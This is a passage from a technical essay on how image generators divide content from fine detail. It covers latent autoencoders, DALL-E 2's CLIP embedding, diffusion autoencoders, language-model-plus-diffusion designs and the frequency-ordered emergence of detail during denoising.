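The boundary between perceptual and semantic compression is a setting that designers tune. At a downsampling factor of 4, the diffusion model must learn much fine detail that the decoder would supply at a factor of 16, even for the same pictures. The best setting also depends on the data. Rombach and colleagues found that ImageNet tolerates less compression than portraits of faces. Designers usually choose the setting by trial and error, because the only reliable test is to train a large generator on the latents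 and look at the results.

This weakens the claim that the model itself learns the separation. Designers decide how much detail the autoencoder discards, and their choice of losses strongly influences which detail it discards. The network learns how to encode the remaining information in the available space.

### DALL-E's picture vocabulary

The first DALL-E used the same two stages, but with a fixed vocabulary instead of continuous numbers. Ramesh and colleagues give the same reason for this design, which is that a model trained to predict pixels uses much of its capacity on fine detail rather than on the coarse structure that makes objects recognisable.

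For each block of 8 by 8 pixels, the encoder scores all 8,192 codes, and the program keeps the one with the highest score as the block's token. Since $8{,}192=2^{13}$, each token carries at most 13 bits, so the 1,024 tokens of a picture fit into 13,312 bits, about 1/118 of the bits in the raw pixels.

The caption adds up to 256 text tokens, which come before the image tokens in the transformer's sequence. For a picture $x$, a caption $y$ and image tokens $z$, the division of labour is

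$$p(x,y,z)=p(x\,|\,y,z)\;p(y,z)$$

The transformer models $p(y,z)$, which covers the caption and the arrangement of the tokens. The decoder handles $p(x\,|\,y,z)$ and turns tokens into pixels.

The comparison with words is loose, because a code describes how a small block looks, and no single code stands for a dog. Ramesh and colleagues show reconstructions in which the texture of a cat's fur and the writing on a shop front are degraded. In their mathematics, they assume that once the tokens are known, the pixels add no information about the caption. This assumption fails when a caption quotes the shop sign, because compression meant to preserve the content has removed some of it.

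DALL-E's autoencoder had neither a perceptual nor an adversarial loss, and the effect shows in a comparison with one of Rombach and colleagues' autoencoders, which has the same grid and a codebook of 16,384 entries. Pixel accuracy is almost the same, with a PSNR of 22.8 for DALL-E and 23.1 for the other, but the FID of the reconstructions is 32.0 and 1.1 respectively. The two autoencoders differ in other ways, but Dieleman also attributes the contrast to the losses.

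### Is the latent just a small picture?

The main objection to calling the latent an abstraction is that it still looks like a small picture, and an abstraction of a scene should be more than a reduced copy. Each position in the grid describes the matching part of the photograph, and when researchers display latents as colours, the animals in them are easy to recognise. In *Generative modelling in latent space*, Dieleman calls such latents "advanced pixels" and says they do not capture the semantics of the image. Stable Diffusion's latent has 16,384 values, only a third more than the 12,288 colour values in a thumbnail of 64 by 64 pixels.

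It takes very little computation to turn the latent into that thumbnail. *Decoding latents to RGB without upscaling*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, gives a single matrix that does it for Stable Diffusion v1.4:

$$\begin{pmatrix}R\\G\\B\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.298&0.187&-0.158&-0.184\\0.207&0.286&0.189&-0.271\\0.208&0.173&0.264&-0.473\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}z_1\\z_2\\z_3\\z_4\end{pmatrix}$$

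Applying the matrix at every position gives a slightly pale but recognisable preview. Raising $z_1$ or $z_2$ raises red, green and blue together, so these two channels mostly control brightness. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) reports a similar result from a statistical analysis, with intensity mainly in the first two channels and hue in the last two.

Newer models have the same kind of structure. In *The Latent Color Subspace*, Pach, Bader and colleagues (2026) encoded 400 pictures, each a single plain colour, with the autoencoder of FLUX, a recent text-to-image model. The averaged latents lay in a three-dimensional subspace, with lightness along one axis, hue as an angle around it and saturation as the distance from it. The flat, familiar arrangement is more informative than the number of dimensions, since plain colours have only three degrees of freedom.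 Pach and colleagues could read the colours of a half-finished picture without running the decoder, and could change them by moving the latent within the subspace.

In *On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues (2026) encoded natural photographs with five autoencoders, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.2. They added the same constant to one latent channel at every position and decoded the result. Small constants changed only the colour, while larger ones also began to alter edges and textures. They also replaced each encoder and decoder with a matrix fitted to its inputs and outputs, and report that these matrices account for much of what the networks do.

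*Noise Crystallization and Liquid Noise* (2024) concludes from a similar approximation that colour and spatial detail are independent in Stable Diffusion's latent, and that the decoder mostly enlarges it. But edges shifted in Santamaria and colleagues' test, which is evidence against full independence. Linear approximations are also bound to look good on pictures, because coarse colour and brightness make up most of the variation in pixel values. A good fit shows that the latent contains a thumbnail of the image, but any other information in the latent would barely affect the fit.

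Lee and colleagues take nearly the opposite view and describe Stable Diffusion's autoencoder as compressing pictures almost to the level of whole objects. When they grouped the latent vectors of a giraffe photograph into two clusters, the giraffe separated from the background, but four clusters did not separate the pattern of its coat. Of the autoencoders they tested, Stable Diffusion's had the least variation among latent vectors within one object, but their figures also show that it was the worst at keeping different objects apart. Low variation within objects is therefore weak evidence that the latent represents objects, and the giraffe may have separated from its background by colour alone. Their broader point, that semantics and detail lie on a continuous scale with parts and patterns in between, agrees with the downsampling results.

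### What the decoder makes up

A decoded latent is sharper than a thumbnail enlarged eight times, partly because the latent holds information that the thumbnail lacks and partly because the decoder generates plausible detail to fill in the rest. Rombach and colleagues' autoencoder, which shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 8 and stores four numbers per position, has a PSNR of 24.2, equivalent to an error of about 16 levels out of 255. Its reconstructions are still very close to real photographs as a set, with an FID of 0.90. FID doesn't compare each reconstruction with its original, so it doesn't penalise detail that is plausible but wrong.

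Dieleman suggests comparing a photograph with its reconstruction. Side by side, the two often look identical, but the differences become obvious when you overlay them and flip back and forth, especially in areas with a lot of texture. In a patch of grass, for example, the latent encodes the presence of grass, and the decoder generates blades that differ from those in the photograph.

Newer autoencoders rely more openly on the decoder to fill in detail. The diffusion decoder of DALL-E 3 improves fine detail in two denoising steps without changing the latents, so the quality of the detail depends heavily on the decoder. Lee and colleagues hide parts of each picture from the encoder during training and make the decoder predict them from the rest. Compared with the Stable Diffusion type of autoencoder, their design lowered the FID of reconstructions from 1.89 to 0.89 and that of generated pictures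 from 6.49 to 5.98, with about an eighth of the parameters. The PSNR also rose from 29.85 to 31.52, so learning to fill in missing detail also helped the decoder reproduce the detail that was there.

### Discarding detail as a first step

One can answer the objection that the latent is just a small picture by arguing that every abstraction begins by discarding what is irrelevant. The latent leaves out individual blades of grass, as a map leaves out trees.

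The reply is correct but incomplete, because the same reasoning would make a JPEG file an abstraction. JPEG discards fine detail that people hardly see, following rules that engineers wrote by hand, and few would call the result an abstract account of the scene. The latent goes one step further than JPEG, to a modest abstraction of texture. It can keep the fact that an area is grassy while dropping the particular blades, so many different lawns have nearly the same description. But it does not abstract the dog on the lawn in this way, and the dog's outline, colours and position stay spread over the grid much as they were in the photograph.

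The latent resembles a picture partly because designers want it to. In *Generative modelling in latent space*, Dieleman considers how easily a generator can learn the latents, in addition to rate and distortion. The most compact code would remove every regularity and look like random bits. But a diffusion network works well on pictures because neighbouring positions are related and the same patterns recur in different places, so the latent has to preserve those regularities. This wastes space, because a patch of empty sky takes up as many numbers as an equally large patch containing the dog's head.

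Some recent autoencoders, such as TiTok and FlowMo, replace the grid with a sequence of tokens that have no fixed positions. FlexTok and Semanticist build a coarse-to-fine sequence on top of an ordinary grid latent, so simple pictures can use fewer tokens. Dieleman judges these latents to be considerably more high-level than the usual grid latents. He places them between advanced pixels and the latents of older autoencoders, which summarised a whole picture in one vector. Other designers take their latents from visual encoders, which discard much more surface detail.

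## Separating a code for content from the rendering of detail

DALL-E 2 separates content from rendering more sharply than a latent diffusion model does. It uses the CLIP image embedding, a single vector of 1,024 numbers that summarizes a picture, whereas a latent diffusion model uses a grid that still resembles the picture. No entry in the vector corresponds to a particular place in the picture.

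### From caption to picture in DALL-E 2

For a picture $x$ with caption $y$ and image embedding $z$, Ramesh and colleagues divide the task as follows:

$$p(x\,|\,y)=p(z\,|\,y)\;p(x\,|\,z,y)$$

The two sides are equal because CLIP always gives the same picture the same embedding. The prior handles the first factor by producing an embedding to suit the caption, and the decoder handles the second by rendering that embedding as a picture.

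The prior is a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters that denoises an embedding instead of an image. It takes the caption, CLIP's text embedding of the caption, the noise level and a noisy image embedding, and estimates the clean image embedding. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate. At generation time, the program makes two embeddings, each in 64 denoising steps, and keeps the one that CLIP scores as the better match for the caption.

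CLIP trains its text and image embeddings to match, so one could skip the prior and give the decoder the text embedding. In a small-scale comparison, this raised the FID from 7.99 to 16.55. A decoder trained on text embeddings from the start reached 9.16. One likely reason is that a caption fits many pictures. The prior picks one, which settles what the caption leaves open, such as the breed of a dog or the style of a painting.

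The decoder has 3.5 billion parameters. It takes the embedding and the caption and produces a picture of 64 by 64 pixels in 250 steps. Two smaller diffusion models then enlarge the picture, in 27 and 15 steps. Neither receives the caption, because Ramesh and colleagues found that including it did not help. The enlarging models can add the remaining detail from the small picture alone.

An experiment with guidance shows that the division has practical effects. Guidance is a way to make a diffusion model follow its instructions more closely. The network estimates the noise once with the condition $c$ (a caption or an embedding) and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference by a factor $s$:

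$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big]$$

Ramesh and colleagues raised $s$ in both DALL-E 2 and GLIDE for the prompt "A green vase filled with red roses sitting on top of table". GLIDE is an earlier OpenAI model that has the same decoder design but works from the caption alone. As $s$ rose, its pictures became more alike in camera angle, colour and size. DALL-E 2's pictures, whose embeddings the prior had already fixed, stayed varied in content while their lighting and shadows became more realistic. People judged DALL-E 2's sets of pictures more diverse than GLIDE's in 70.5% of comparisons. They preferred DALL-E 2 for realism in 48.9% and for match with the caption in 45.3%, so the extra variety came with a small loss of accuracy.

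### The embedding and the leftover noise

An embedding of 1,024 numbers cannot specify every pixel. To describe an existing picture in full, Ramesh and colleagues use a pair $(z,x_T)$, in which $x_T$ is the starting noise that leads the decoder to that exact picture. They find it with DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,z)$$

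At each step, the sampler estimates the clean picture and the noise, then mixes the two estimates again at the next lower noise level. With $t+1$ in place of $t-1$, the same rule turns a photograph into noise. Running the sampler as usual from that noise, with the same embedding, recovers nearly the same photograph.

At the decoder's resolution, $x_T$ contains 12,288 numbers, twelve times as many as the embedding. Ramesh and colleagues describe $x_T$ as "all of the residual information" that the decoder needs, so it may include layout as well as texture if the embedding misses some of the layout.

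### What the embedding keeps and loses

To find out what the embedding misses, Ramesh and colleagues kept it fixed and let the sampler add fresh noise in each round. Whatever changes across the resulting pictures is missing from the embedding, and whatever stays the same is probably in it. Variations of a surrealist painting kept its clock and its style, and variations of a logo kept its overlapping strokes and colour gradients, while shapes and orientations changed.

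This result doesn't fit a split between objects and surface appearance, because the embedding keeps style and colour gradients, which are surface properties, but only loosely fixes orientation, which is part of a scene's arrangement. The method is also limited because a decoder trained on millions of pictures can restore some things without using the embedding. If every variation of a portrait has two eyes, the reason may only be that faces nearly always do.

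Ramesh and colleagues also blended two pictures by rotating one picture's embedding step by step towards the other's and decoding each stage with the same noise. Content and style changed together. Captions can also set the direction of a change. Subtracting the text embedding of "a photo of a landscape in winter" from that of "a photo of a landscape in fall" gives a vector that points from winter to autumn, and rotating a winter photograph's embedding part of the way towards that vector makes the scene look autumnal. These edits work because CLIP puts words and pictures in one space, so they are best suited to differences that people describe in words.

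In a third experiment, Ramesh and colleagues shortened the embedding using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most and ranks them. They could rebuild the embeddings from the first 319 of 1,024 directions with an average squared error below 1%. They then decoded a handful of pictures using 20 to 320 directions. With few directions, the decoder produced the right general kind of thing, such as food and perhaps a container, and as more were added it produced tomatoes and a bottle, then their particular shapes. The ranking runs from general to specific, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of abstraction than anything in a latent grid, where keeping less information mostly gives a coarser picture. However, the evidence is a few examples judged by eye, and the researchers did not measure at what point each kind of information appears.

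### Misplaced attributes, garbled lettering and written labels

DALL-E 2 often attaches a property to the wrong object. Given "a red cube on top of a blue cube", it confuses the colours more often than GLIDE. To locate the fault, Ramesh and colleagues computed the CLIP embeddings of existing pictures and decoded them back into images. This test bypasses the prior, but the reconstructions still swapped colours between objects and got relative sizes wrong. They suspect that the embedding records which objects and colours are present but not which colour belongs to which object. CLIP's training may explain this, because it rewards picking the right caption out of a batch, and a batch will rarely contain the same caption with two colours exchanged.

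The researchers had also passed the caption straight to the decoder, partly hoping it would supply such links, but this helped little. The failure matters for the claim that the embedding holds semantic content, because that content includes how objects are arranged, and the two orders of the cubes differ only in arrangement.

Lettering fails in a similar way. For the prompt "A sign that says deep learning", DALL-E 2 draws signs with jumbled letters. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the embedding does not record spelling precisely. The text encoder makes this worse by splitting captions into tokens that are often whole words, so the network never receives the individual letters. DALL-E 2 also renders scenes with a lot of small detail, such as Times Square, poorly. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the decoder's base resolution of 64 by 64 pixels.

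A written label can make CLIP misclassify an object, usually without changing the object the decoder draws. For a picture of an apple with a label reading "iPod" stuck on it, CLIP gives "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%. When Ramesh and colleagues decoded the embedding of such a picture, they mostly got apples and never an iPod. CLIP's classification depends only on how close the embedding is to each of a few text embeddings, whereas the decoder uses all 1,024 numbers in the embedding. The embedding can therefore contain information about the apple even when CLIP misclassifies the picture. Every study that judges content by comparing CLIP embeddings calls for the same caution, since a single similarity score can miss much of what the vector contains.

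### Learning the content code together with the generator

DALL-E 2 takes its content code from a network that was already trained. *Diffusion Autoencoders* (Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues, 2021) instead trains the code and the generator together, without captions or labels. An encoder turns a clean picture $x_0$ into a vector $z_{\text{sem}}$ of 512 numbers, and a U-Net takes that vector as an extra input while it removes noise. The usual denoising loss trains both networks, with $z_{\text{sem}}=\text{Enc}(x_0)$ in place of the encoded caption.

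The encoder improves by passing on the information that helps the U-Net most, which is information about the picture that the U-Net cannot recover from the noisy version. The U-Net uses the code vector to scale each channel of its activations by the same factor at every position, so the code cannot directly change one corner of the picture separately from the rest.

As in DALL-E 2, running DDIM backwards yields a second code, the noise $x_T$. For a 128-by-128-pixel image, this noise contains 49,152 numbers, so the content code makes up about 1% of the full description.

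Preechakul and colleagues tested this separation on faces. When they fixed the content code and drew the noise at random, the person stayed recognisably the same, but details of the hair, skin, eyes and mouth changed. Changing the content code produced a different person, with a different face shape and lighting. They measured the effect with LPIPS, a distance that works like the perceptual loss of an autoencoder. Lower values mean the reconstruction looks more like the original.

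| Training examples | Numbers in the content code | Noise | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 512 | Computed from the photograph | 0.011 |
| 130 million | 512 | Random | 0.073 |
| 130 million | None (ordinary diffusion model) | Computed from the photograph | 0.063 |
| 48 million | 512 | Random | 0.092 |
| 48 million | 256 | Random | 0.105 |
| 48 million | 128 | Random | 0.124 |
| 48 million | 64 | Random | 0.162 |

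A content code of 512 numbers, combined with random noise, reproduces a face almost as well as the 49,152 numbers of an ordinary diffusion model's noise code. But the distance between the reproduction and the original rises steadily as the content code gets shorter, and no length marks the point where the code has captured the content and only detail remains. The designers set the division between content and detail by choosing the code's length, as the designers of a latent diffusion model do by choosing the downsampling factor.

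### Editing a face through its content code

Linear classifiers can detect many attributes of a face from the content code alone. Preechakul and colleagues trained them on 40 labelled attributes, such as a smile or glasses, and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a random picture with the attribute gets a higher score than a random picture without it. The average was 0.925, compared with 0.891 for the 512-number code of StyleGAN, a different type of face generator.

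A classifier of this kind also gives a recipe for editing. Its weights form a vector $w$ that points towards faces with the attribute, so the program moves the code along it and leaves the noise unchanged:

$$z'_{\text{sem}}=z_{\text{sem}}+s\,w$$

The researchers chose $s$ for each picture so that the classifier became as confident as it is for a typical real example. To check that the person stayed the same, they used a face-recognition network to compare the pictures before and after the edit, with a score of 1 meaning identical. The similarity score was 0.98 for adding wavy hair, 0.89 for changing apparent age, 0.82 for adding a smile and 0.62 for changing apparent sex. StyleGAN scored lower on all four, partly because its code reproduces the original photograph less accurately.

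The edited smiles came close to real ones by FID (9.19, compared with 11.15 for unsmiling faces). The wavy-hair edit lowered FID only from 25.04 to 20.80, so its identity score may be high partly because it changed so little.

The list of attributes also shows how much surface appearance a "semantic" code can contain. The classifiers reached 0.96 for stubble and for pale skin and 0.97 for heavy makeup, but only 0.77 for an oval face and 0.74 for a pointy nose. People may disagree more about which noses are pointy, so the lower scores need not mean that the code represents shape poorly. But stubble is a texture by almost any definition, and the content code includes it. The noise determines where each hair goes. As with grass in an autoencoder's latent, the content includes the presence of a texture but not its exact arrangement, which counts as detail.

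The division also depends on the picture resembling the training data. When Preechakul and colleagues used a model trained on faces to encode a horse, the reconstruction looked close to the original, but traces of the horse were visible in the noise code. The same happened with a face shifted to the right. The content code could not describe these pictures well, so the noise code held the rest, including the layout. The training faces are framed so uniformly that their layout hardly varies. The researchers also trained models on horses and bedrooms, but they tested attributes and identity on faces. They note that tasks involving spatial reasoning may need a code that includes positions.

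### Captions or reconstruction as the source of the split

The second step in the argument that image generators perform abstraction is the claim that the model arrives at the separation itself. DALL-E 2 gives this step little support. Its designers chose to use a content code, took it from CLIP, and kept CLIP unchanged while they trained the prior and the decoder. The generator learned to use the embedding but had no influence on what the embedding contains. CLIP learned what to encode without detailed instructions, but it was trained to match images with captions, so what it keeps partly reflects what people choose to write about pictures.

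Diffusion autoencoders do better on this point because the encoder is trained without labels for attributes such as smiles or glasses. Researchers used labels only afterwards, to find directions that already existed in the code. So a network can learn a description that corresponds to human categories by learning to reconstruct pictures.

Even so, the designers built in two codes, made one a hundred times smaller and gave it no spatial layout. A short code trained to reduce squared error will tend to capture whatever varies most between pictures, which in centred portraits includes lighting, face shape and hair colour. Simple methods such as PCA also find broad variation of this kind. Preechakul and colleagues compared their code with StyleGAN's but not with a PCA code of equal length, so the attribute scores don't show how much of the structure requires a diffusion model.

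The two systems also discard different things. A caption seldom mentions the exact pose of a head, and DALL-E 2's embedding only loosely determines such properties. In reconstruction, a wrong pose causes a large error because it misplaces many pixels, so training favors codes that record pose. Two content codes of similar length can therefore differ in which properties of an image they record as content.

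Preechakul and colleagues also turned their autoencoder into a full generator by training a second diffusion model to produce content codes. This model plays the same role as DALL-E 2's prior, but doesn't use a caption. With 10 denoising steps, the FID for faces was 20.80, compared with 29.56 for an ordinary diffusion model. With 100 steps the scores were closer, at 10.59 and 12.03, and for horses the ordinary model was slightly ahead. So a separate content code makes generation faster, but a diffusion model can produce good pictures without one.

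### Language models that plan and diffusion models that render

Many designs from 2025 and 2026 keep DALL-E 2's division of labour but replace the prior with a large language model. The language model determines what the picture should contain and encodes this as tokens or feature vectors, which a diffusion model then renders. Developers hope that the language model's general knowledge carries over to image generation, so that a prompt such as "An animal with a long nose" produces an elephant.

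*BLIP3-o* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides image generation into three stages. A language model that can also process pictures, with its weights kept fixed, produces output that guides a diffusion model. The diffusion model produces 64 CLIP feature vectors, and a second diffusion model turns these into pixels.

They also trained two versions of the same small language model on about 25 million pictures, one to produce CLIP features and the other to produce an autoencoder's latents. The CLIP version followed prompts better on two benchmarks, while the autoencoder version had the better FID. Chen and colleagues give more weight to prompt following, and point out that GPT-4o's pictures scored a poor FID of about 30 on the same test set. Their result fits the idea that a content code is easier for a language model to predict.

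A third version shows why the first stage needs diffusion. When the researchers trained the language model to predict the CLIP features directly by squared error, the system produced almost the same picture every time for a given prompt. Squared error is lowest when the model predicts the average of all suitable answers for a prompt, which does not vary. A content code therefore contains many choices that the prompt does not determine, and some part of the system has to make them at random.

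The successor model, *BLIP3o-NEXT* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2025), uses a different code. SigLIP2, a visual encoder of the CLIP type, turns each training picture into 729 tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Each token represents one patch of a 27 by 27 grid, so the code again has positions, unlike DALL-E 2's embedding. The language model learns to predict these tokens one after another. A diffusion model then receives the language model's internal activations for the tokens and produces an autoencoder latent, which a decoder turns into pixels.

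One of their experiments indicates that the token stage in this system controls a good part of composition and lettering, the two abilities that DALL-E 2 lacked. They improved the language model by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores finished pictures and training makes high-scoring choices more likely. One score measured whether the right objects appeared with the right colours and positions, and another measured whether lettering was legible. Both composition and lettering improved while the diffusion model stayed fixed, so the improvement must have come from better tokens.

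The resulting score of 0.91 on GenEval, a benchmark for objects, counts, colours and positions, should be treated with some caution because training used GenEval's own scoring program. The weakest category remained giving two objects their correct colours, at 0.79.

When someone asks an image editor for a new background, the rest of the photograph should stay the same, but the encoder's content tokens lack the pixel-level detail for that. Chen and colleagues therefore also give the diffusion model the original picture's autoencoder latent, both through cross-attention and alongside the starting noise. They found that using both routes preserved the original best. The latent serves the same purpose as $x_T$ in the two-part codes of DALL-E 2 and diffusion autoencoders. *A Dual Stream Visual Tokenizer for LLM Image Generation* (2025) builds the same pairing into the tokens, with one set for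 high-level semantics and another for pixels.

The division between planning and rendering varies between systems. In Alibaba's Qwen-Image, a language model with 7 billion parameters mainly encodes the prompt, and a diffusion model with 20 billion does most of the generation. It scores 0.87 on GenEval, close to BLIP3o-NEXT. Chen and colleagues conclude that most of these designs perform about equally well. Good pictures are therefore not evidence that a system has a separate content stage, since a large diffusion model can handle both planning and rendering.

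### Lettering on both sides of the division

GLM-Image, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), makes the division explicit even in training. Its model card, *GLM-Image*, describes a 9-billion-parameter language model that first produces about 256 tokens as a compact plan and then expands them to between 1,000 and 4,000. A 7-billion-parameter diffusion decoder renders the image from these tokens. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-Image uses semantic tokens* explains that the tokens carry both colour and meaning, unlike codes optimised for visual reconstruction.

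Zhipu AI trained the two parts by reinforcement learning with separate rewards, listed in *Refining Words in Pictures*. The company rewarded the language model for matching the prompt, for legible text and for visual appeal. It rewarded the decoder for legible text, for correct hands and for closeness to a reference picture, as measured by LPIPS.

Legible text appears on both lists because a sign is readable only if the tokens specify the right words and the decoder draws the thin strokes correctly. The decoder also has its own encoder for the characters it must draw, so it receives some of the content directly. This seems to help. GLM-Image got 91% of words right on a benchmark of text in pictures, the best result in the card's comparison, although it trailed several competitors on following general prompts.

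The model card calls the language model's rewards "low-frequency" and the decoder's "high-frequency". These labels are misleading if read literally as spatial frequencies. Whether a picture matches its prompt can depend on a single small object, and a hand with six fingers is wrong whether the hand is large or small in the picture. The labels describe how the developers planned to divide the work between the two networks rather than a measured property of them.

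### What OpenAI and Google disclose

The most widely used image generators may have a similar design, but their developers have not confirmed it. In *BLIP3-o*, Chen and colleagues hypothesize that GPT-4o combines a language model with a diffusion model. Five months later, *BLIP3o-NEXT* states this as fact without citing any confirmation from OpenAI.

OpenAI has said less about later models. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reports that OpenAI spoke of a "GPT for images" but declined to specify whether ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, uses diffusion, token prediction or both. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode in which the system can reason and search the web while making a picture. This adds a planning stage in language but leaves open how the image model itself represents content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT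 Images 2.5 System Card* covers training data and safety tests but not the architecture.

Google's documentation is similarly brief about architecture. The *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) states that the model is based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to that model's card. Chen and colleagues list Google's Nano Banana image models among the systems that combine a language model with diffusion, again without a source. Outside researchers can test how well these products follow prompts, but they cannot fix a content code and resample the noise, the experiment that revealed the division between content and detail in DALL-E 2 and in diffusion autoencoders.

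## Why coarse structure is generated before fine detail

A diffusion model usually settles the broad layout of a picture in its early denoising rounds and adds fine detail in the later ones. Designers do not have to build this order in, the way OpenAI built a content code into DALL-E 2. The order can be derived from how strong the coarse and fine patterns in photographs are and what kind of noise designers add, neither of which depends on the network. The order alone therefore does not show that the model chooses the content first and the texture afterwards.

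### Spatial frequency and the power law

Any picture is a sum of waves, which are patterns of light and dark stripes that differ in width, direction, strength and position. The Fourier transform calculates each wave's strength and its phase (the position of its stripes). A wave's spatial frequency is its number of light-dark cycles per pixel. In a picture 256 pixels wide, a wave that completes one cycle across the width has a frequency of 1/256. The highest frequency along a row is 0.5, at which neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark. The transform loses no information, so running it backwards returns the same picture.

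The power of a wave is the square of its strength. In photographs, power falls steeply as frequency rises, roughly according to a power law:

$$P(f)\propto f^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is usually close to 2. At exactly 2, waves that are twice as fine have a quarter of the power, and waves that are 100 times as fine have 1/10,000 of it. In *Diffusion is spectral autoregression*, Dieleman (2024) averaged the spectra of a set of ImageNet photographs and measured an exponent of 2.454. He suggests that man-made objects raise the exponent because their smooth surfaces and straight edges contain relatively little fine detail.

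### How noise hides fine detail first

The noise in a standard diffusion model is white, which means that it has the same power at every frequency. The Fourier transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so the noising equation applies to each frequency separately. Let $C_i$ be the signal variance of frequency $i$, or how much that wave varies from one picture to another. At step $t$ the signal has variance $a_tC_i$ and the noise has variance $1-a_t$, which gives the signal-to-noise ratio that Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) use in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*:

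$$\text{SNR}_t(i)=\frac{a_t\,C_i}{1-a_t}$$

Signal and noise are equally strong when this ratio is 1, which happens at $a_t=1/(1+C_i)$. Take a low frequency with $C=100$ and a high one with $C=0.01$. The low frequency reaches the point of equality at $a_t=1/101$, or about 0.01, and the high frequency at $a_t=1/1.01$, or about 0.99. On Ho and colleagues' schedule of 1,000 steps, the ratios develop as follows:

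| Noising step | $a_t$ | Ratio at the low frequency | Ratio at the high frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.998 | 53,000 | 5.3 |
| 28 | 0.990 | 9,600 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.897 | 870 | 0.087 |
| 500 | 0.079 | 8.5 | 0.00085 |
| 675 | 0.0099 | 1.0 | 0.0001 |

The noise overtakes the fine detail within the first 30 steps but doesn't overtake the coarse structure until about step 675. Generation runs through the same steps in reverse, so the coarse wave emerges after about 325 steps and the fine wave only in the last 30.

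In each round, the network can estimate only what the noisy picture gives some evidence for. *Spectrum Matching* (Ning, Li et al., 2026) shows that the best possible denoiser recovers at least a fraction $\text{SNR}/(1+\text{SNR})$ of the power at a given frequency. In the example, this minimum at step 500 is about 90% for the coarse wave and less than 0.1% for the fine one. A network can exceed the minimum by inferring fine waves from coarser ones, since a sharp outline needs many waves in a fixed arrangement. Without such clues, its estimate is a blurry average of the possibilities.

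Measurements on trained models agree with the derivation. Ning and colleagues compared the error of JiT, a diffusion model that works directly on pixels, with the error from always predicting the average picture of a class. The 3.2% of frequencies below 0.1 cycles per pixel accounted for 95% of JiT's improvement over that baseline, while the 80% above 0.25 accounted for 1%. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) measured how much a noisy picture still reveals about the clean one at each scale. Fine scales lost this information far earlier than coarse ones, and the same asymmetry appeared while JiT was generating pictures.

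### Diffusion as approximate autoregression

Language models and the first DALL-E are autoregressive, meaning that they base each element of a sequence on those before it. Dieleman argues that image diffusion models do something similar with frequencies. In his account, added noise hides the finest detail in a photograph first and coarser structure later, so adding noise is roughly the same as blurring. Each denoising round then roughly predicts the next finer band of frequencies from the coarser ones. He credits the idea to a 2022 paper by Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin.

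The power law also gives an approximate waterline. If $C=Kf^{-\alpha}$ for some constant $K$, the highest frequency at which the signal is still as strong as the noise is

$$f_{\max}(t)=\left(\frac{K\,a_t}{1-a_t}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=2$, the ratio $a_t/(1-a_t)$ has to quadruple for the visible range of frequencies to double.

Dieleman makes clear that the comparison with language models is loose. A language model finishes one word before it starts the next, whereas neighbouring frequencies emerge from the noise together over a wide transition zone. The cut-off at a ratio of 1 is arbitrary. The power law describes an average over many photographs, and the spectrum of a single photograph can have bumps that change the order.

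Sound is a useful test because its spectrum has a different shape. When Dieleman averaged the spectra of recorded speech and music, power peaked at around 300 to 400 Hz instead of falling steadily. White noise still covers the weakest frequencies first, but in audio waveforms these are not always the highest, so the model no longer generates frequencies in order from low to high. The power law reappeared when he converted the recordings to mel-spectrograms, picture-like charts of how strong each pitch is over time. Many audio diffusion models work on these charts, and he suggests the power law may be one reason they do well.

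Falck and colleagues used recordings from the same collection but list audio among the data types that follow the power law. Both descriptions can be right, because Falck and colleagues kept frequencies up to about 11,000 Hz and smoothed the curve to show the overall trend, and a peak at 300 to 400 Hz sits in the lowest 4% of that range.

### Noising all frequencies at the same rate

If white noise causes the order, a different kind of noise should remove it. Falck and colleagues tested this by giving the noise at each frequency the same variance as the signal. In the example, the noise variance would be 100 at the low frequency and 0.01 at the high one. $C_i$ then cancels out, and every frequency has the same signal-to-noise ratio, $a_t/(1-a_t)$, at every step. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) proposes a similar approach, using noise whose spectrum resembles that of images.

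Coarse and fine frequencies did emerge together in the models that Falck and colleagues trained this way. To test whether quality suffered, they trained standard and equal-rate models on small photographs of objects (CIFAR10, 32 by 32 pixels), faces (CelebA, 64 by 64) and churches (LSUN Church, 128 by 128). For a fair comparison, they matched the average signal-to-noise ratio across frequencies at every step, both by fitting the equal-rate process to a schedule for standard diffusion and by fitting standard diffusion to a schedule for the equal-rate process. The table gives the FIDs with 1,000 sampling steps.

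| Schedule designed for | Noise | CIFAR10 | CelebA | LSUN Church |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard diffusion | Standard | 17.70 | 8.62 | 23.22 |
| Standard diffusion | Equal-rate | 15.73 | 8.56 | 19.80 |
| Equal-rate process | Standard | 13.85 | 6.59 | 20.09 |
| Equal-rate process | Equal-rate | 13.63 | 10.37 | 24.05 |

Falck and colleagues conclude that standard diffusion and the equal-rate process perform equally well. That is reasonable overall, but each does much better than the other in some comparisons. With the schedule designed for the equal-rate process, standard diffusion wins clearly on faces, with an FID of 6.59 against 10.37 (lower is better), and also wins on churches. With the schedule designed for standard diffusion, the equal-rate process wins on objects and churches. It also needs fewer steps for churches, where it led by 10 and 13 points with only 50 steps. A second implementation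 of FID reversed the result in two of the six comparisons at 1,000 steps, both of them close. The choice of schedule seems to matter about as much as the order of frequencies.

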